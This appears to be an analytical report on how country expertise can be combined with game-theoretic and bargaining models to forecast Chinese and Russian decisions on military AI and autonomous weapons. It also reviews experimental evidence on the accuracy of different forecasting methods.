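The Party's distrust of its officers can be a reason both to use military AI and to limit it. Software that assesses a battle gives leaders in Beijing a second opinion and may help an officer they consider weak. But the Party controls its army by choosing officers, watching them and punishing them, and it can't punish a program. It therefore has a reason to keep a person in charge of each decision.

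This second motive is partly an inference. Writers in *PLA Daily* usually argue that only a human commander can bear responsibility for war, and articles that defend human command on operational grounds outnumber those that defend it on grounds of party control by well over 20 to 1. Lim cautions that professional language can also serve political purposes. There is some evidence that China limits AI command in practice. Chen reports in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces, and that scientists confined a "virtual commander" to a laboratory at the National Defense University, where it leads simulated wars.

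In a simple model, a state hands decisions to machines as soon as they decide better and faster than people. To represent China, a modeler could treat the Party leadership and the officer corps as separate players and subtract a penalty for losing control from the leadership's payoff. Suppose a machine that decides alone is worth 10 more in combat than one that only advises, and the penalty is 15. The leadership will then keep a human in charge. If China were losing a war, the military gain might rise above 15 and the leadership could change its choice.

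The forecast also depends on which reason for human control matters most. Some of the PLA writers covered in a review from the US National Defense University (NDU Press, 2025) argue only that current AI is too limited to replace people completely, and some expect machine decision-making to advance in phases. If AI's current limits are the main objection, that objection will weaken as AI improves, but one based on responsibility might not.

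Lim thinks Xi's purges of the high command and the PLA's spending on AI come from the same distrust. In January 2026 China's defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the head of its joint staff. Only two of the commission's seven members are left: Xi and a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. But the reasons for the removals are uncertain. The purges may have made machine advice more attractive to Xi, but they can't explain why the PLA first wanted it, because the PLA's doctrine already centered on AI in 2020.

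An army can also keep a person in charge officially but not in practice. An inexperienced officer who has seen superiors disappear may find it safer to approve a machine's recommendation than to overrule it. Lim's counts could not show this, because the official rule would stay the same.

### Practice without a war

The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979. *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, describes how the PLA uses detailed wargames and predictive models to make up for its lack of combat experience. According to The Decoder's summary, officers and soldiers already use AI to simulate battlefields and the enemy's behavior.

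The same lack of experience makes these simulations harder to build. According to The Decoder, the PLA lacks much of the data it needs to train military AI, including classified images of military equipment and the electromagnetic signatures of radars and weapons. Some of the data has to come from its own units, and Lim argues that the purges give officers a reason to falsify it. A commander who fears punishment may exaggerate a unit's readiness, and software trained on the report will repeat the exaggeration. Systems trained mainly on sensor data, such as those that track submarines, are less affected.

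Lim found about 340 articles in *PLA Daily* that connected AI with the quality or management of data. None described how fear of the purges could lead to false reports, and how those reports could lead to bad AI. Censorship could explain this omission just as well as ignorance. The commission's disciplinary rules of late 2025 warn against "fabricated training results," so the leadership does know that units fake results.

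The RAND model assumes that each government knows its own chances, but Xi may not know the PLA's. A leader who trusted software trained on inflated reports would think the army stronger than it was and might take more risks, while one who knew the reports were false might become more cautious. Modelers have good reason to doubt Xi's estimate, but they cannot tell from the evidence whether it is too high or too low.

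### Civilian AI and the value of second place

China's 2017 plan made the "deep integration" of AI with the economy, society and national defense a main objective, according to the Lancaster study. This fits evidence cited by Abraham and colleagues that China may care more about diffusion, which would raise *B*. If *B* is 70 instead of 20, the gain from jumping ahead falls from 16 to 6, and a shared loss of 10 is enough to make restraint stable.

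Hu's warning would lower the same payoff. To put a number on that payoff, a forecaster would need to know whether officials who think like Hu or officials who run the civilian economy have more influence over the decision. The forecaster can't tell from the plan alone, because it also calls for AI in military command, and a government can value both everyday use and being first.

Civilian policy also affects who the players are. The PLA can draw on many suppliers, such as the 1,560 organizations that won AI contracts, and Probasco and colleagues found requests to use models from DeepSeek, a commercial AI company. To keep a promise to limit military AI, Beijing would have to control the work of many of these organizations as well as its own troops.

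### What Russia has used in Ukraine

Bendett's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* relied mainly on Russian-language media and the writings of Russian officers and military scientists. These writers expected machines to replace people in military operations eventually, but wanted people firmly in control for now. Bendett warned that Russia's forces often fell short of official claims, and found it hard to tell whether they had used AI in Ukraine at all. The Network for Strategic Analysis, a Canadian research group, described the Russian armed forces as "low-tech" and expected them to fall further behind because of sanctions and the departure of computer specialists.

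By 2026 the evidence had changed. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Bondar (2026) concluded that Russia had probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2U drones found no equipment for communicating with an operator, but enough computing power to recognize and select targets. In combat, the drones chose targets on their own and flew in coordinated groups, using visual markings. The Ukrainian outlet Frontliner reports in *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* that Ukrainian forces intercepted one near Pokrovsk in October 2025.

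Such drones are still unusual, and most drones in the war need an operator. In an interview with Scott Douglas Jacobsen, Bendett said that early forms of AI autonomy adapt poorly to fast-changing conditions.

The specialists were right that Russia would not lead in AI research. Bondar found that it isn't trying to, and that Russian developers adapt models publicly released by American, European and Chinese companies, such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. Russia was able to field an autonomous drone without leading in AI research. In the RAND model's terms, it relies on *B*.

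Electronic warfare explains the drone more simply than Russian culture does, because an operator can't guide a drone by radio when the enemy jams the signal. Suppose a piloted drone hits its target 50 percent of the time with a clear signal and 5 percent of the time when jammed, while an autonomous one hits 25 percent of the time either way. The autonomous drone is the better choice if the enemy jams more than about 56 percent of flights. The US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* similarly argues that constraints forced Russia into choices about AI that worked well on the battlefield.

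A modeler who knew how much jamming to expect could therefore have forecast the V2U without reading Russian, but would also have needed to know how much Russia's leaders cared about the drone's mistakes. According to Bondar, Russia has kept developing and using the drone despite civilian casualties. This suggests that its leaders put little value on avoiding harm to Ukrainian civilians, though it is poor evidence of how they would weigh a danger to Russia itself.

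Bondar's research also identifies players outside the government. Several successful drones began as "garage" projects by civilian engineers and volunteers, and the state paid for mass production only after the drones had proved effective at the front. Anyone watching only the defense ministry's plans would have learned of them late. Other AI policy is becoming more centralized. In February 2026 Vladimir Putin created a presidential commission on AI whose members include the defense minister and the director of the FSB, the domestic security service. A model that treats Russia as a single player may fit its decisions about large AI projects better than its decisions about drones.

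### Why Russia opposes a treaty

Since 2014, governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in a United Nations forum that decides by consensus, so Russia can block any agreement. Russia says that people must remain responsible for the use of force, that each state should decide how to ensure this, and that existing law is sufficient. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) lists the safeguards Russia considers acceptable. They include a way to intervene or switch the weapon off, but also testing, training, and limits on where and what the weapon may attack. A commander could therefore argue that careful planning was enough human control, even for a drone like the V2U that nobody can recall.

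Human control doesn't guarantee restraint either, so an analyst who predicts that Russia will keep people in control can't infer that it will spare civilians. Russian operators steer some short-range drones through fiber-optic cables, which the enemy can't jam, and UN reports and Human Rights Watch investigations describe deliberate attacks on civilians. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians in 2025, according to the Lieber Institute.

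Russia opposes a treaty, although a state that expects to stay behind the United States and China in AI might want rules that slow them down. One explanation is that Russia's leaders see their country as a great power and resent rules that others write for it. At the UN, Russian diplomats have objected to definitions that would divide weapons into good and bad ones to suit a group of states. Anna Nadibaidze's *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (FPRI, 2022) traces the wider Russian debate through speeches, press reports and military journals. The Network for Strategic Analysis also links Russia's work on autonomous drones to its view of itself as a great power competing with the United States and NATO.

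A modeler could represent this as a payoff for status, which Russia would lose by accepting rules it had not helped to shape. Russia's official security policy already listed great-power standing as a national interest in 2000, long before the UN debate. This earlier evidence of the desire for status makes the payoff different from the repair that Green and Shapiro criticized in the theory of voting.

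But status may not be needed to explain Russia's position. The United States also says existing law is sufficient, though its leaders see their country's place in the world differently. Russia may simply want to keep weapons it finds useful. Diplomats can talk about sovereignty and equality for either reason, so we can't tell from their speeches which matters more. A better test would be to offer Russia the same limits in two ways. If status matters most, Russia should be more willing to accept them in a treaty it negotiates as an equal with Washington than in one drafted by a large group of states.

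### Boasts, secrets and abandoned plans

Russia's record also shows that announcements can lead analysts to expect a weapon much too early and from the wrong company. In 2021 the drone maker Kronshtadt presented Grom, an unmanned combat aircraft that was supposed to direct a swarm of up to ten smaller drones. Two years later the company announced a partnership with another manufacturer to develop swarm software, which Bondar takes as a sign that Kronshtadt's own efforts had failed. At a 2024 arms show it presented only a new version of the airframe. Bondar found no public evidence that any such swarm had entered service, and Ukrainian soldiers could not confirm one either.

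Secrecy can also lead researchers to underestimate a program, because a weak program and a well-hidden one both leave little evidence to find. Bendett notes that Russia's main plan for military robots, from 2014, is classified, and that Russia has published less about military AI since invading Ukraine. China publishes only some of its procurement requests. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA publishes them partly to reach companies it has not worked with before, so the published requests may leave out work that its usual suppliers can do.

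Bondar looked beyond official claims by following more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, including some closed groups of engineers and volunteers, and by interviewing Ukrainian soldiers. Captured drones provide stronger evidence, because examiners can check whether they contain the parts their makers claim. But the Ukrainians who examine them are at war with Russia and may have reasons to publicize some findings and withhold others.

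Nobody has comparable evidence for the PLA because it isn't fighting a war. Forecasts about Chinese autonomous weapons therefore depend more on what the PLA writes and tries to buy, and they warrant less confidence.

### The same weapons in three armies

*The Culture of Military Innovation* (Adamsky, 2010) compares how the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel responded to precision-guided weapons, and the sensors and computers that direct them, in the late Cold War. The comparison is a test of whether culture changes what armies do with new technology. Soviet officers developed a theory of how these weapons would transform war before their army had them. The Americans built the weapons but took about a decade to rethink how to fight with them. Israel was the first to use them in battle in the new way, in Lebanon in 1982, but the last to develop a theory.

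The American case is the most revealing because the United States had both the weapons and the Soviet ideas. Adamsky writes in *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs* that the CIA followed the Soviet debate closely and translated a major Soviet book on the subject in 1974. American intelligence still forecast that in the 1980s the new technologies would improve individual weapons but not revolutionize war. A small Pentagon office led by Andrew Marshall persuaded others to take the Soviet view seriously only around 1990. Adamsky blames the delay on a strategic culture in which Americans treated military problems as engineering problems and had little interest in foreign ideas.

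Some evidence counts against this. William Perry, who ran Pentagon research, said in 1978 that precision weapons could revolutionize warfare. The military historian Azar Gat argues that American and NATO planners were designing doctrines around them in the 1970s, at about the same time as the Soviet theorists. Adamsky finds this persuasive but replies that the Americans still saw the weapons mainly as a way to make existing forces more effective.

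Farley (2010), in *Sunday Book Review*, points out that the three cases are also not independent. Soviet officers were reacting to American weapons, the Israelis combined American technology with Soviet ideas, and the Americans later learned from Soviet journals. Each army's circumstances could explain much of the sequence. The Soviets had to plan against weapons they could not yet build, which gave them a reason to start with theory. The Americans already had the technology, and Israel had a war to fight. A rational-choice model that included these circumstances might predict the same sequence without using culture as a factor.

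Crosbie (2010), in *Dima Adamsky, The Culture of Military Innovation*, also objects that Adamsky puts Russia and Israel in the same one of his two types of national culture, although the Soviet Union developed its theory first and Israel last. A national culture of analytical thinkers also can't explain Marshall's office, whose members were American too. Crosbie suggests looking at the cultures of particular organizations instead, which would fit the American delay better and bring Adamsky's explanation closer to Allison's account of organizations and their routines.

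Russia's drones also give reason to doubt that putting theory first is a lasting part of Russian strategic culture. A lasting habit should have appeared again with AI, but drones first developed in garages reached the front before the state adopted them, and the V2U apparently attacked without an operator although Russian military writers had wanted people to stay in control.

Adamsky's comparison is still useful to a modeler because it shows that a state can have a technology for years before understanding its value. In the RAND model, each government has a settled estimate of *A*, what it would gain by being first. But American leaders had precision weapons for about a decade before most of them came to share the Soviet estimate of what those weapons could do. A forecaster who assumed they would change how they fought as soon as the weapons worked would have been about ten years early.

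## How is country knowledge put into a formal model?

Adamsky found that three armies understood the same new weapons differently. The simplest way to include such a finding in a formal model is to give each state its own payoffs, which requires only a small change to RAND's 2025 model of the AI race.

### Separate payoffs for each state

Abraham and colleagues suggested that the two states' payoffs might differ because one state gains more from being first or can more easily push the dangers of AGI onto others.

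The table below uses invented numbers. Both states keep the earlier values of 100 for *A*, 20 for *B* (the value of second place) and 0.3 for *x*, so each would gain 16 by jumping ahead. They disagree about *c*, the shared cost of rushing, which the hasty state puts at 10 and the cautious state at 25. The last column shows what happens if the hasty state values second place at 60 instead of 20.

| Hasty state | Cautious state | Payoffs to hasty and cautious | Payoffs if hasty state's *B* is 60 |
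|---|---|---|---|
| baseline | baseline | 60, 60 | 80, 60 |
| baseline | accelerated | 34, 51 | 62, 51 |
| accelerated | baseline | 66, 19 | 78, 19 |
| accelerated | accelerated | 50, 35 | 70, 35 |

With *B* at 20, the hasty state accelerates whatever its rival does. The cautious state would hold back if its rival did (60 against 51), but it knows its rival will accelerate, so it does better by accelerating too (35 against 19).

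If specialists studied the hasty state, they might conclude that it mainly wants AGI for its factories and hospitals, and so values second place at 60. Its gain from jumping ahead would then fall to 0.2 × 40, or 8, which is less than the cost of 10. It would prefer to hold back if its rival did (80 against 78), so mutual restraint would become stable. Mutual racing would also remain stable, and the hasty state would have to be more than 80 percent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself.

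Any expert error enters the model through the estimate of *B*. In this example, the forecast changes when *B* passes 50. Chinese documents on the spread of AI don't give a value for *B*, so two specialists could read the same ones and estimate it at 45 and 55. In the model, a race is certain at 45 and restraint is possible at 55.

Analysts can avoid the after-the-fact repairs that Green and Shapiro criticized by writing down this estimate before anyone knows whether the states will race.

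### Rivals who misjudge each other

In the games described so far, each state knows what the other wants. In a game of incomplete information, the modeler lists the types of government the rival might have and gives each type a probability, which changes as the rival acts.

In this example, Washington is cautious and Beijing knows it. Washington can't tell whether Beijing is hasty or cautious, and *B* is 20 for both types. Since a hasty Beijing will race regardless, Washington should hold back only if it is more than 64 percent sure that Beijing is cautious. If it is only 60 percent sure, it races. A cautious Beijing expects this and races too, so each gets 35 instead of the 60 it could have had.

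Washington could not rely on an announcement from Beijing that it is cautious, because a hasty government would announce the same thing. A costly signal is a sacrifice that only one type of government would find worthwhile. For example, Beijing might let foreign inspectors into its main AI laboratories and lose secrets worth 20. If the inspections persuaded Washington to hold back, a cautious Beijing would gain 25 from mutual restraint (60 instead of 35), so it would accept them. A hasty Beijing would gain only 16 by then accelerating alone (66 instead of 50), so it would refuse. Washington could therefore infer from Beijing's acceptance that it is cautious.

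Country experts are needed here to estimate how much inspections would reduce Beijing's payoff. If the laboratories open to inspectors are showpieces and the real work happens elsewhere, the reduction might be only 5. A hasty government would then accept inspections too, and if Washington believed the signal, its payoff would be 19. Experts can also make the estimate too low. A Party that keeps control partly through secrecy may find even a short visit damaging, and Americans who would hardly mind the same visit may dismiss a sincere offer.

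Bates thought this kind of theory could explain cultural differences without assuming that anyone is irrational. People who start with the same expectations form different beliefs if they live through different events. Even people who see the same event will draw different conclusions if they disagree about what sort of person would have caused it. A historian of China can help by finding out both what its leaders have lived through and what they take a given American act to mean.

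In a game of incomplete information, Washington may be unsure of Beijing's preferences, but the true ones are among the possibilities it considers. A hypergame drops that requirement and lets the two sides see different games. If Washington assumes that Beijing fears a rushed AGI as much as it does, it sees a coordination game, and may expect restraint and hold back. Beijing, which fears this less and puts the harm at 10, accelerates. Beijing then gets 66 and Washington 19, whereas a model in which both sides knew the payoffs would have forecast that both would race. The opposite mistake is also possible, where two cautious governments race, although neither wants to, because each is certain the other is hasty.

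To build a hypergame, an expert has to estimate both what Beijing wants and what Beijing thinks Washington wants, and so has more chances to be wrong. An analyst can explain almost any outcome by assuming some misperception, so hypergames are useful for forecasting only if the analyst writes down each side's view of the game in advance.

### Bargaining inside a government

The models above treat a state as a single player. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) describes two versions of a model that forecasts the result of bargaining among many players, who can be the ministries and factions of one government. The model has been used to forecast what policy Beijing would adopt toward Taiwan's role in the Asian Development Bank, and whether China would face serious internal instability in 1989.

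The analyst first turns the decision into a scale. Country experts then give each player three numbers. Its position is the point on the scale it is asking for. Its influence is how far it could persuade the others if every player tried its hardest. Its salience is how much priority it gives the issue.

In an invented example, four Chinese actors decide whether to pledge that people will control the use of force. The scale runs from 0, for no pledge, to 100, for a promise that a person will approve every attack. For simplicity, Beijing signs some form of pledge if the result is above 50. Each actor's weight is its influence multiplied by its salience.

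| Actor | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party leadership | 80 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Army command | 30 | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Foreign ministry | 90 | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| State arms makers | 10 | 40 | 50% | 20 |

The starting forecast is the average position, weighted in this way:

(50 × 80 + 40 × 30 + 10 × 90 + 20 × 10) / (50 + 40 + 10 + 20) = 6,300 / 120 = 52.5.

So Beijing signs, but only just. The next table changes one expert estimate at a time and leaves the others alone.

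| Changed estimate | From | To | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership's position | 80 | 60 | 44.2 |
| Leadership's salience | 50% | 30% | 47.0 |
| Army's influence | 50 | 75 | 49.3 |
| Foreign ministry's position | 90 | 70 | 50.8 |

Three of the four changes reverse the forecast. Misjudging the leadership's position by 20 points moves the result by more than 8 points, because the leadership has 50 of the 120 units of weight. The same mistake about the foreign ministry moves it by less than 2 points. Unfortunately, foreigners often meet Chinese diplomats but rarely learn what the top leaders think.

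Influence is also hard to score because it changes. Mokry (2025) finds that the influence of China's foreign policy experts depends on how close their institutions are to the party-state and on how clearly the leadership signals that it wants advice. Even experts at less connected institutions can affect policy when demand for advice suddenly rises. Suppose a group of AI scientists joins the four actors above, with a position of 90 and a salience of 100 percent. If the leadership asks for their help and their influence rises from 5 to 30, the forecast rises from 54 to 60.

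The weighted average is only the starting point for the bargaining. In the older version of Bueno de Mesquita's model, each player then considers whether to challenge each of the others. In *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, Scholz, Calbert and Smith pieced together the model's steps from his publications. For European Union decisions, however, Christopher Achen found that the weighted average did as well as or better than more complicated models.

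In a contest between the leadership and the army, other actors support whichever side is closer to their own position, so the foreign ministry backs the leadership and the arms makers back the army. Each side then has a weight of 60 and an even chance of winning a fight. The model treats the target's salience as the probability that it will fight, so the army resists a challenge 80 percent of the time. The leadership therefore prevails with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. By the same reasoning, the army would prevail in a challenge to the leadership with probability 0.75. If winning is worth 1, losing −1 and no change 0, the expected value of a challenge is 0.2 for the leadership and 0.5 for the army. When both sides expect to gain, as here, the model forecasts a conflict with an uncertain result. When only one does, it forecasts that the other will compromise or give in.

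A China specialist might well object to the 0.75. The army does so well in the model because the leadership gives the pledge only middling priority, which the model converts into a 50 percent chance of giving way. But Xi Jinping has removed most members of the Central Military Commission, and he may not give way to a general merely because he was busy with other matters. If so, the model's rule for turning priority into a chance of giving way would be wrong even if the experts' numbers were accurate.

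The result also depends on what the players expect to happen if they do nothing. Suppose the leadership sees an even chance that the army will drift toward a compromise by itself. If that drift would be worth more than 0.4 to the leadership, waiting is better than issuing a challenge worth 0.2. The model's parameter *Q*, which experts do not supply, is the probability that nothing changes without a challenge. Scholz and colleagues found that lowering *Q* from 1 to 0.5 changed the kind of outcome forecast for some pairs of players.

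After each round of challenges, players move to the best offers they have received, and a new round begins. One of Bueno de Mesquita's published examples concerned how many years European governments would wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars. The weighted average of the ten countries' positions was 7.4 years. His model gave 8.35, or 9.05 if the governments were willing to negotiate a little longer, and the governments agreed on 8.83. In the reconstruction by Scholz and colleagues, the forecast was 8.4 years after one round and 9.9 after the next four, then fell to 7.4 before rising again. They saw no reason to expect the forecast to converge, so it depended partly on when the analyst stopped. They also failed to reproduce an example from a 1997 paper, and concluded that it was too early to build on the model. Bueno de Mesquita had not published the code, which belonged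 to his former firm.

The newer version adds a fourth number from the experts, for how much a player prefers reaching an agreement to standing firm. Players are also unsure whether a rival is a hawk, who would rather coerce than compromise, or a dove, and whether it would fight back if coerced. Every pair plays the game in both directions, so four actors play 12 games in each round. The players start by treating each type as equally likely and then update by Bayes's rule, so an expert who is certain that the army is full of hawks cannot enter that belief directly. Bueno de Mesquita calls some of the other rules arbitrary, including the one for ending the game.

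The fourth number seems to matter. He had expert estimates of it for nine European Union decisions, and the median error on those decisions was 7.7 percent. When he replaced every estimate with 50, the error rose to between 10 and 16 percent, depending on how he measured influence.

Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, argues that this is the right way to use country experts. They know many facts, he writes, but their training doesn't teach them to turn facts into predictions. During the Cold War, liberals and conservatives agreed on how many weapons each side had, but liberals forecast disaster without arms control, while conservatives expected strong deterrence to keep the peace. A model can keep experts from jumping from the facts to the conclusion they favor.

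This is persuasive for some inputs and less so for others. The foreign ministry's demands may be on record, but "the army's influence is 50" is a judgment, and an expert who expects the army to win may raise the number without noticing. Scholz and colleagues point out that Bueno de Mesquita had not published his method for getting numbers from experts, so outsiders could not check for this bias.

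He deals with uncertain inputs by running the model many times with slightly different numbers and reporting the range of results. This helps if some experts guess too high and others too low. But if they all learned about the army from the same few defectors or newspapers, they will err in the same direction and the range will be in the wrong place.

An important advantage of this model over most others in this section is that its inputs can be fixed before the decision. Bueno de Mesquita says that journals accepted or published hundreds of his forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. Using old data doesn't guarantee that all the inputs were fixed in advance. In *Judging Judgment*, he uses data from 1980 to forecast how democratic about 100 countries would become between 1981 and 2008. But he took the rule for estimating each government's flexibility from those data from work published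 in 2009, when the outcomes were already known.

KAPSARC (2015), a Saudi energy research center, has since made this kind of model easier to inspect by introducing an open-source toolkit for modeling collective decisions. Efird, Lester and Wise used the toolkit in *Analyzing Coalitions in China's Policy Formulation* to study which coalitions might form in the Chinese elite over reforming state-owned energy companies. They describe the inputs as subjective and use the model to compare scenarios. Researchers could build a similar model for military AI, and a critic who thought it understated the army's influence could change that number and run it again.

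### A game built for one case

Bueno de Mesquita uses the same game for every country and changes the inputs. In their 1998 book *Analytic Narratives*, Bates, Avner Greif, Margaret Levi, Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and Barry Weingast instead build a separate game for each historical case. The researcher reads the history to learn who the players were, what they wanted and what they could do, then writes this down as a game, solves it, and works out what else should be true if the game is right. The researcher then returns to the records to check, and changes the game if the records contradict it.

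Greif's chapter is about medieval Genoa, where rival clans fought for control. In 1194 the Genoese began to hire an outsider, the *podestà*, to govern for a limited term with his own soldiers. In Greif's model, the *podestà* had enough soldiers to help one clan defend itself against the other but too few to seize the city, so each clan had less to gain from attacking. Country knowledge determines the whole structure of this game, including its players, moves and payoffs.

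The social theorist Jon Elster attacked the book in a 2000 review, "Rational Choice History: A Case of Excessive Ambition". He objected that the contributors often lacked independent evidence of what people had believed and intended, and relied too much on the fit between the model and what happened. He also thought they were too quick to treat groups as single actors and neglected emotions and other motives that don't involve calculation.

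Elster's first objection is especially serious for forecasting. The researcher already knows the outcome and can adjust the game until it produces that outcome. Bates proposed checking what else the game implies, but this is a test only if the researcher has not yet seen the relevant records. It also tests only an explanation, and a forecaster would also have to say in advance what the same game implies for a future case. For instance, an analyst who had used a game to explain China's current rules on AI command could state what would have to change before the Party let a machine give orders.

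Few people have the training to put country knowledge into a formal model well. Bates warned that most young scholars could not master both a region and formal methods before they came up for tenure, and he wanted departments to give them credit for the time they spent learning.

### Turning speeches into beliefs

Researchers use operational-code analysis to estimate what a leader believes about politics. Nathan Leites developed it in the 1950s to study the Bolsheviks, and Alexander George later organized it around ten questions. Five are about how the leader thinks politics works, including whether it is mostly harmony or conflict and how much control a person can have over history. The other five are about how to act, including how to choose goals and handle risks.

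Researchers once answered these questions by careful reading, but now they often use software. A program finds the verbs in a speech, records whether the speaker's side or someone else is acting, and grades each action from hostile to cooperative. The usual score for control over history is the share of actions that the speaker attributes to their own side. A Chinese leader who mentions 20 actions by China and 80 by others would score 0.20.

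Feng and He (2018), in *Prospect Theory, Operational Code Analysis, and Risk-Taking Behaviour*, scored 73 of Xi's speeches on foreign affairs from 2008 to 2015. They combined the scores with prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people avoid risks when they think they are winning and take them when they think they are losing. They assumed that a leader whose sense of control has risen thinks he is winning and so should back away from a crisis.

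Xi's score was significantly higher in 2014 than before he took power. China calmed two crises that year. It moved an oil rig into waters that Vietnam also claimed, but withdrew it in July, a month ahead of schedule. After a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American patrol plane, Beijing negotiated with Washington over rules for such encounters. Feng and He also found that the score of Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, fell from 0.28 in 2011 to 0.14 in 2012, when China took a hard line in island disputes with the Philippines and Japan.

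The pattern fits the theory in both cases, but the sample is only two leaders, and the evidence for Hu in 2012 comes from six speeches. A leader who addresses more international meetings in one year may talk more about other countries, which would lower the score even if the leader's beliefs had not changed. Feng and He also grouped the speeches by calendar year, so the 2014 scores combine what Xi said before and after the crises. This matters because getting through a crisis might itself make a leader feel more in control.

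The study came out after the crises, so it is an explanation, not a forecast. But an analyst could use the same method to forecast whether China is likely to back down in its next crisis, by scoring Xi's speeches every year and choosing the reference point beforehand.

To use the scores in a model of the AI race, a modeler would also have to convert them into payoffs or probabilities. A leader who sees the world as hostile presumably thinks American restraint is less likely. But nobody has shown whether a particular score should mean a 60 percent or a 70 percent chance of restraint. In the RAND model, that difference can determine whether Beijing races.

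A China specialist would have a more basic doubt about whether the speeches reveal Xi's beliefs at all. Feng and He used official English translations, so the software counted verbs that government translators had chosen. They also acknowledge that Xi's statements may express a consensus within the leadership. RAND research on *tifa*, the set phrases of the Chinese Communist Party, supports this possibility. Party leaders debate the phrases in internal documents, then use them in public to announce collective assessments and new policies to the officials who must carry them out. A program that counts a set phrase as Xi's own wording will therefore attribute the Party's position to him personally.

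A specialist who knows the Party's usual phrases can learn things from a speech that counting verbs would not reveal. If the Party weakened its usual phrase about human command of AI weapons, the specialist would notice at once, but the share of verbs attributed to China might not change.

*Tifa* are less of a problem for researchers measuring collective beliefs. *An Operational Code Analysis of China's National Defense White Papers* (2018) applies the same method to the defense policy documents China published between 1998 and 2015, and treats the results as the shared beliefs of three generations of leaders. Shared beliefs may be more useful than Xi's private ones for forecasting what the Chinese state will do. But the government writes these documents partly for foreign readers and may describe itself as more restrained than it is.

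## Which forecasting methods have been more accurate in tests?

The best tests measured how well game theorists, formal models and experts forecast decisions whose outcomes they didn't know. Those decisions concerned strikes, takeovers, European regulations and changes of government, and none involved AI.

### Game theorists and role-players

The most direct comparison is *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002). Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, gave forecasters short descriptions of six real conflicts, most of them disguised, and asked them to pick the actual decision in each from a list of possible ones. Random guesses would have been right 27 percent of the time.

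Green emailed 558 game theorists, and 21 of them made 99 forecasts. They had a median of about six years' experience and spent nearly 40 minutes on each conflict. People with no special knowledge made another 207 forecasts using unaided judgment. The third method was role-playing. For a pay dispute between nurses and their managers, for example, each group had two people playing managers, two playing union negotiators and one playing a mediator. They negotiated, usually for 45 minutes to an hour, and Green took the group's decision as its forecast. Eighteen of the 22 groups chose the settlement that the real nurses and managers had reached.

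On average across the six conflicts, the game theorists were right 37 percent of the time, the unaided group 28 percent and the role-players 64 percent. The theorists led the unaided group only because of one case, in which a drug company's board had interests that conflicted with its customers' and no customer took part in the decision. They were right about that case 84 percent of the time. Without it, their score falls to 28 percent, which is what guessing would give. Green cites the economist Herbert Gintis, who thinks people behave like the self-interested actors of economic theory mainly in impersonal markets, and the drug company case resembled one.

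Commentators suggested that game theory might do better on other kinds of conflict. Green therefore looked up which kinds game theorists had published forecasts about, and added three new cases in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005). One was a 1975 dispute in which Syria dammed the Euphrates and Iraq and Syria massed troops on their border. Green also dropped the drug company case because the company's customers never interacted with its board. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

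| Conflict | Chance | Students, unaided | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Football players' share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
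| Iraq and Syria over water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The averages come from 354 forecasts by students, 101 by 23 game theorists and 105 by groups of role-players. The role-players beat the theorists in all eight conflicts, which would happen by luck about once in 256 times if the two methods were equally good. Experience didn't help the theorists, as those with less than five years were right 38 percent of the time and those with five or more were right 29 percent of the time. Pooling forecasts widened the gap, because the role-players' most common answer was right in seven of the eight conflicts and the theorists' was right in three.

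Few people would have expected this result. When Green and a colleague asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate they thought each group's forecasts would be, the median answers were 50 percent for game theorists and 40 percent for role-players.

The theorists did best on the dispute between Iraq and Syria, which was the only conflict between governments and the case most similar to a forecast about military AI. That result rests on eight forecasts about one dispute, so it justifies little more than running further tests on international cases.

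Green also tested people with expertise in conflicts. Their unaided judgment was right about one time in three, no better than chance. They did better with structured analogies, in which an expert lists similar past conflicts, rates how similar each one is, and bases the forecast on how the closest ones ended. Experts working alone made 60 forecasts this way, and 45 percent were right. Knowing about past cases seems to have helped only when the experts had to use that knowledge systematically.

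### What the experiments leave open

Green concedes that there is no evidence that any of the theorists built a formal model. Reading a page about a takeover and picking an answer within 40 minutes is very different from how Abraham and colleagues modeled the AI race. In the first study, Green asked the theorists how they had reached each forecast, and five economics students rated the answers from 0 to 10 for signs of game-theoretic knowledge. The average rating was only 2.6. Forecasts rated 3 or higher were right 48 percent of the time and the others 33 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiments therefore show that knowing game theory doesn't make a person's quick judgment much better, but they provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts made by writing down a game and solving it.

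J. Scott Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, answered several other objections. Some reviewers thought there were too few participants, but he replied that surveys of experts need only five to 20 people because each expert draws on knowledge of how many others behave. He answered the concern that the volunteers were unrepresentative by arguing that any bias favored the game theorists, since the keenest of them had chosen to take part, while many of the role-players were students who happened to be in class. He also checked whether Green had picked conflicts unusually hard to judge, and found that role-playing reduced errors about equally in easy and hard ones.

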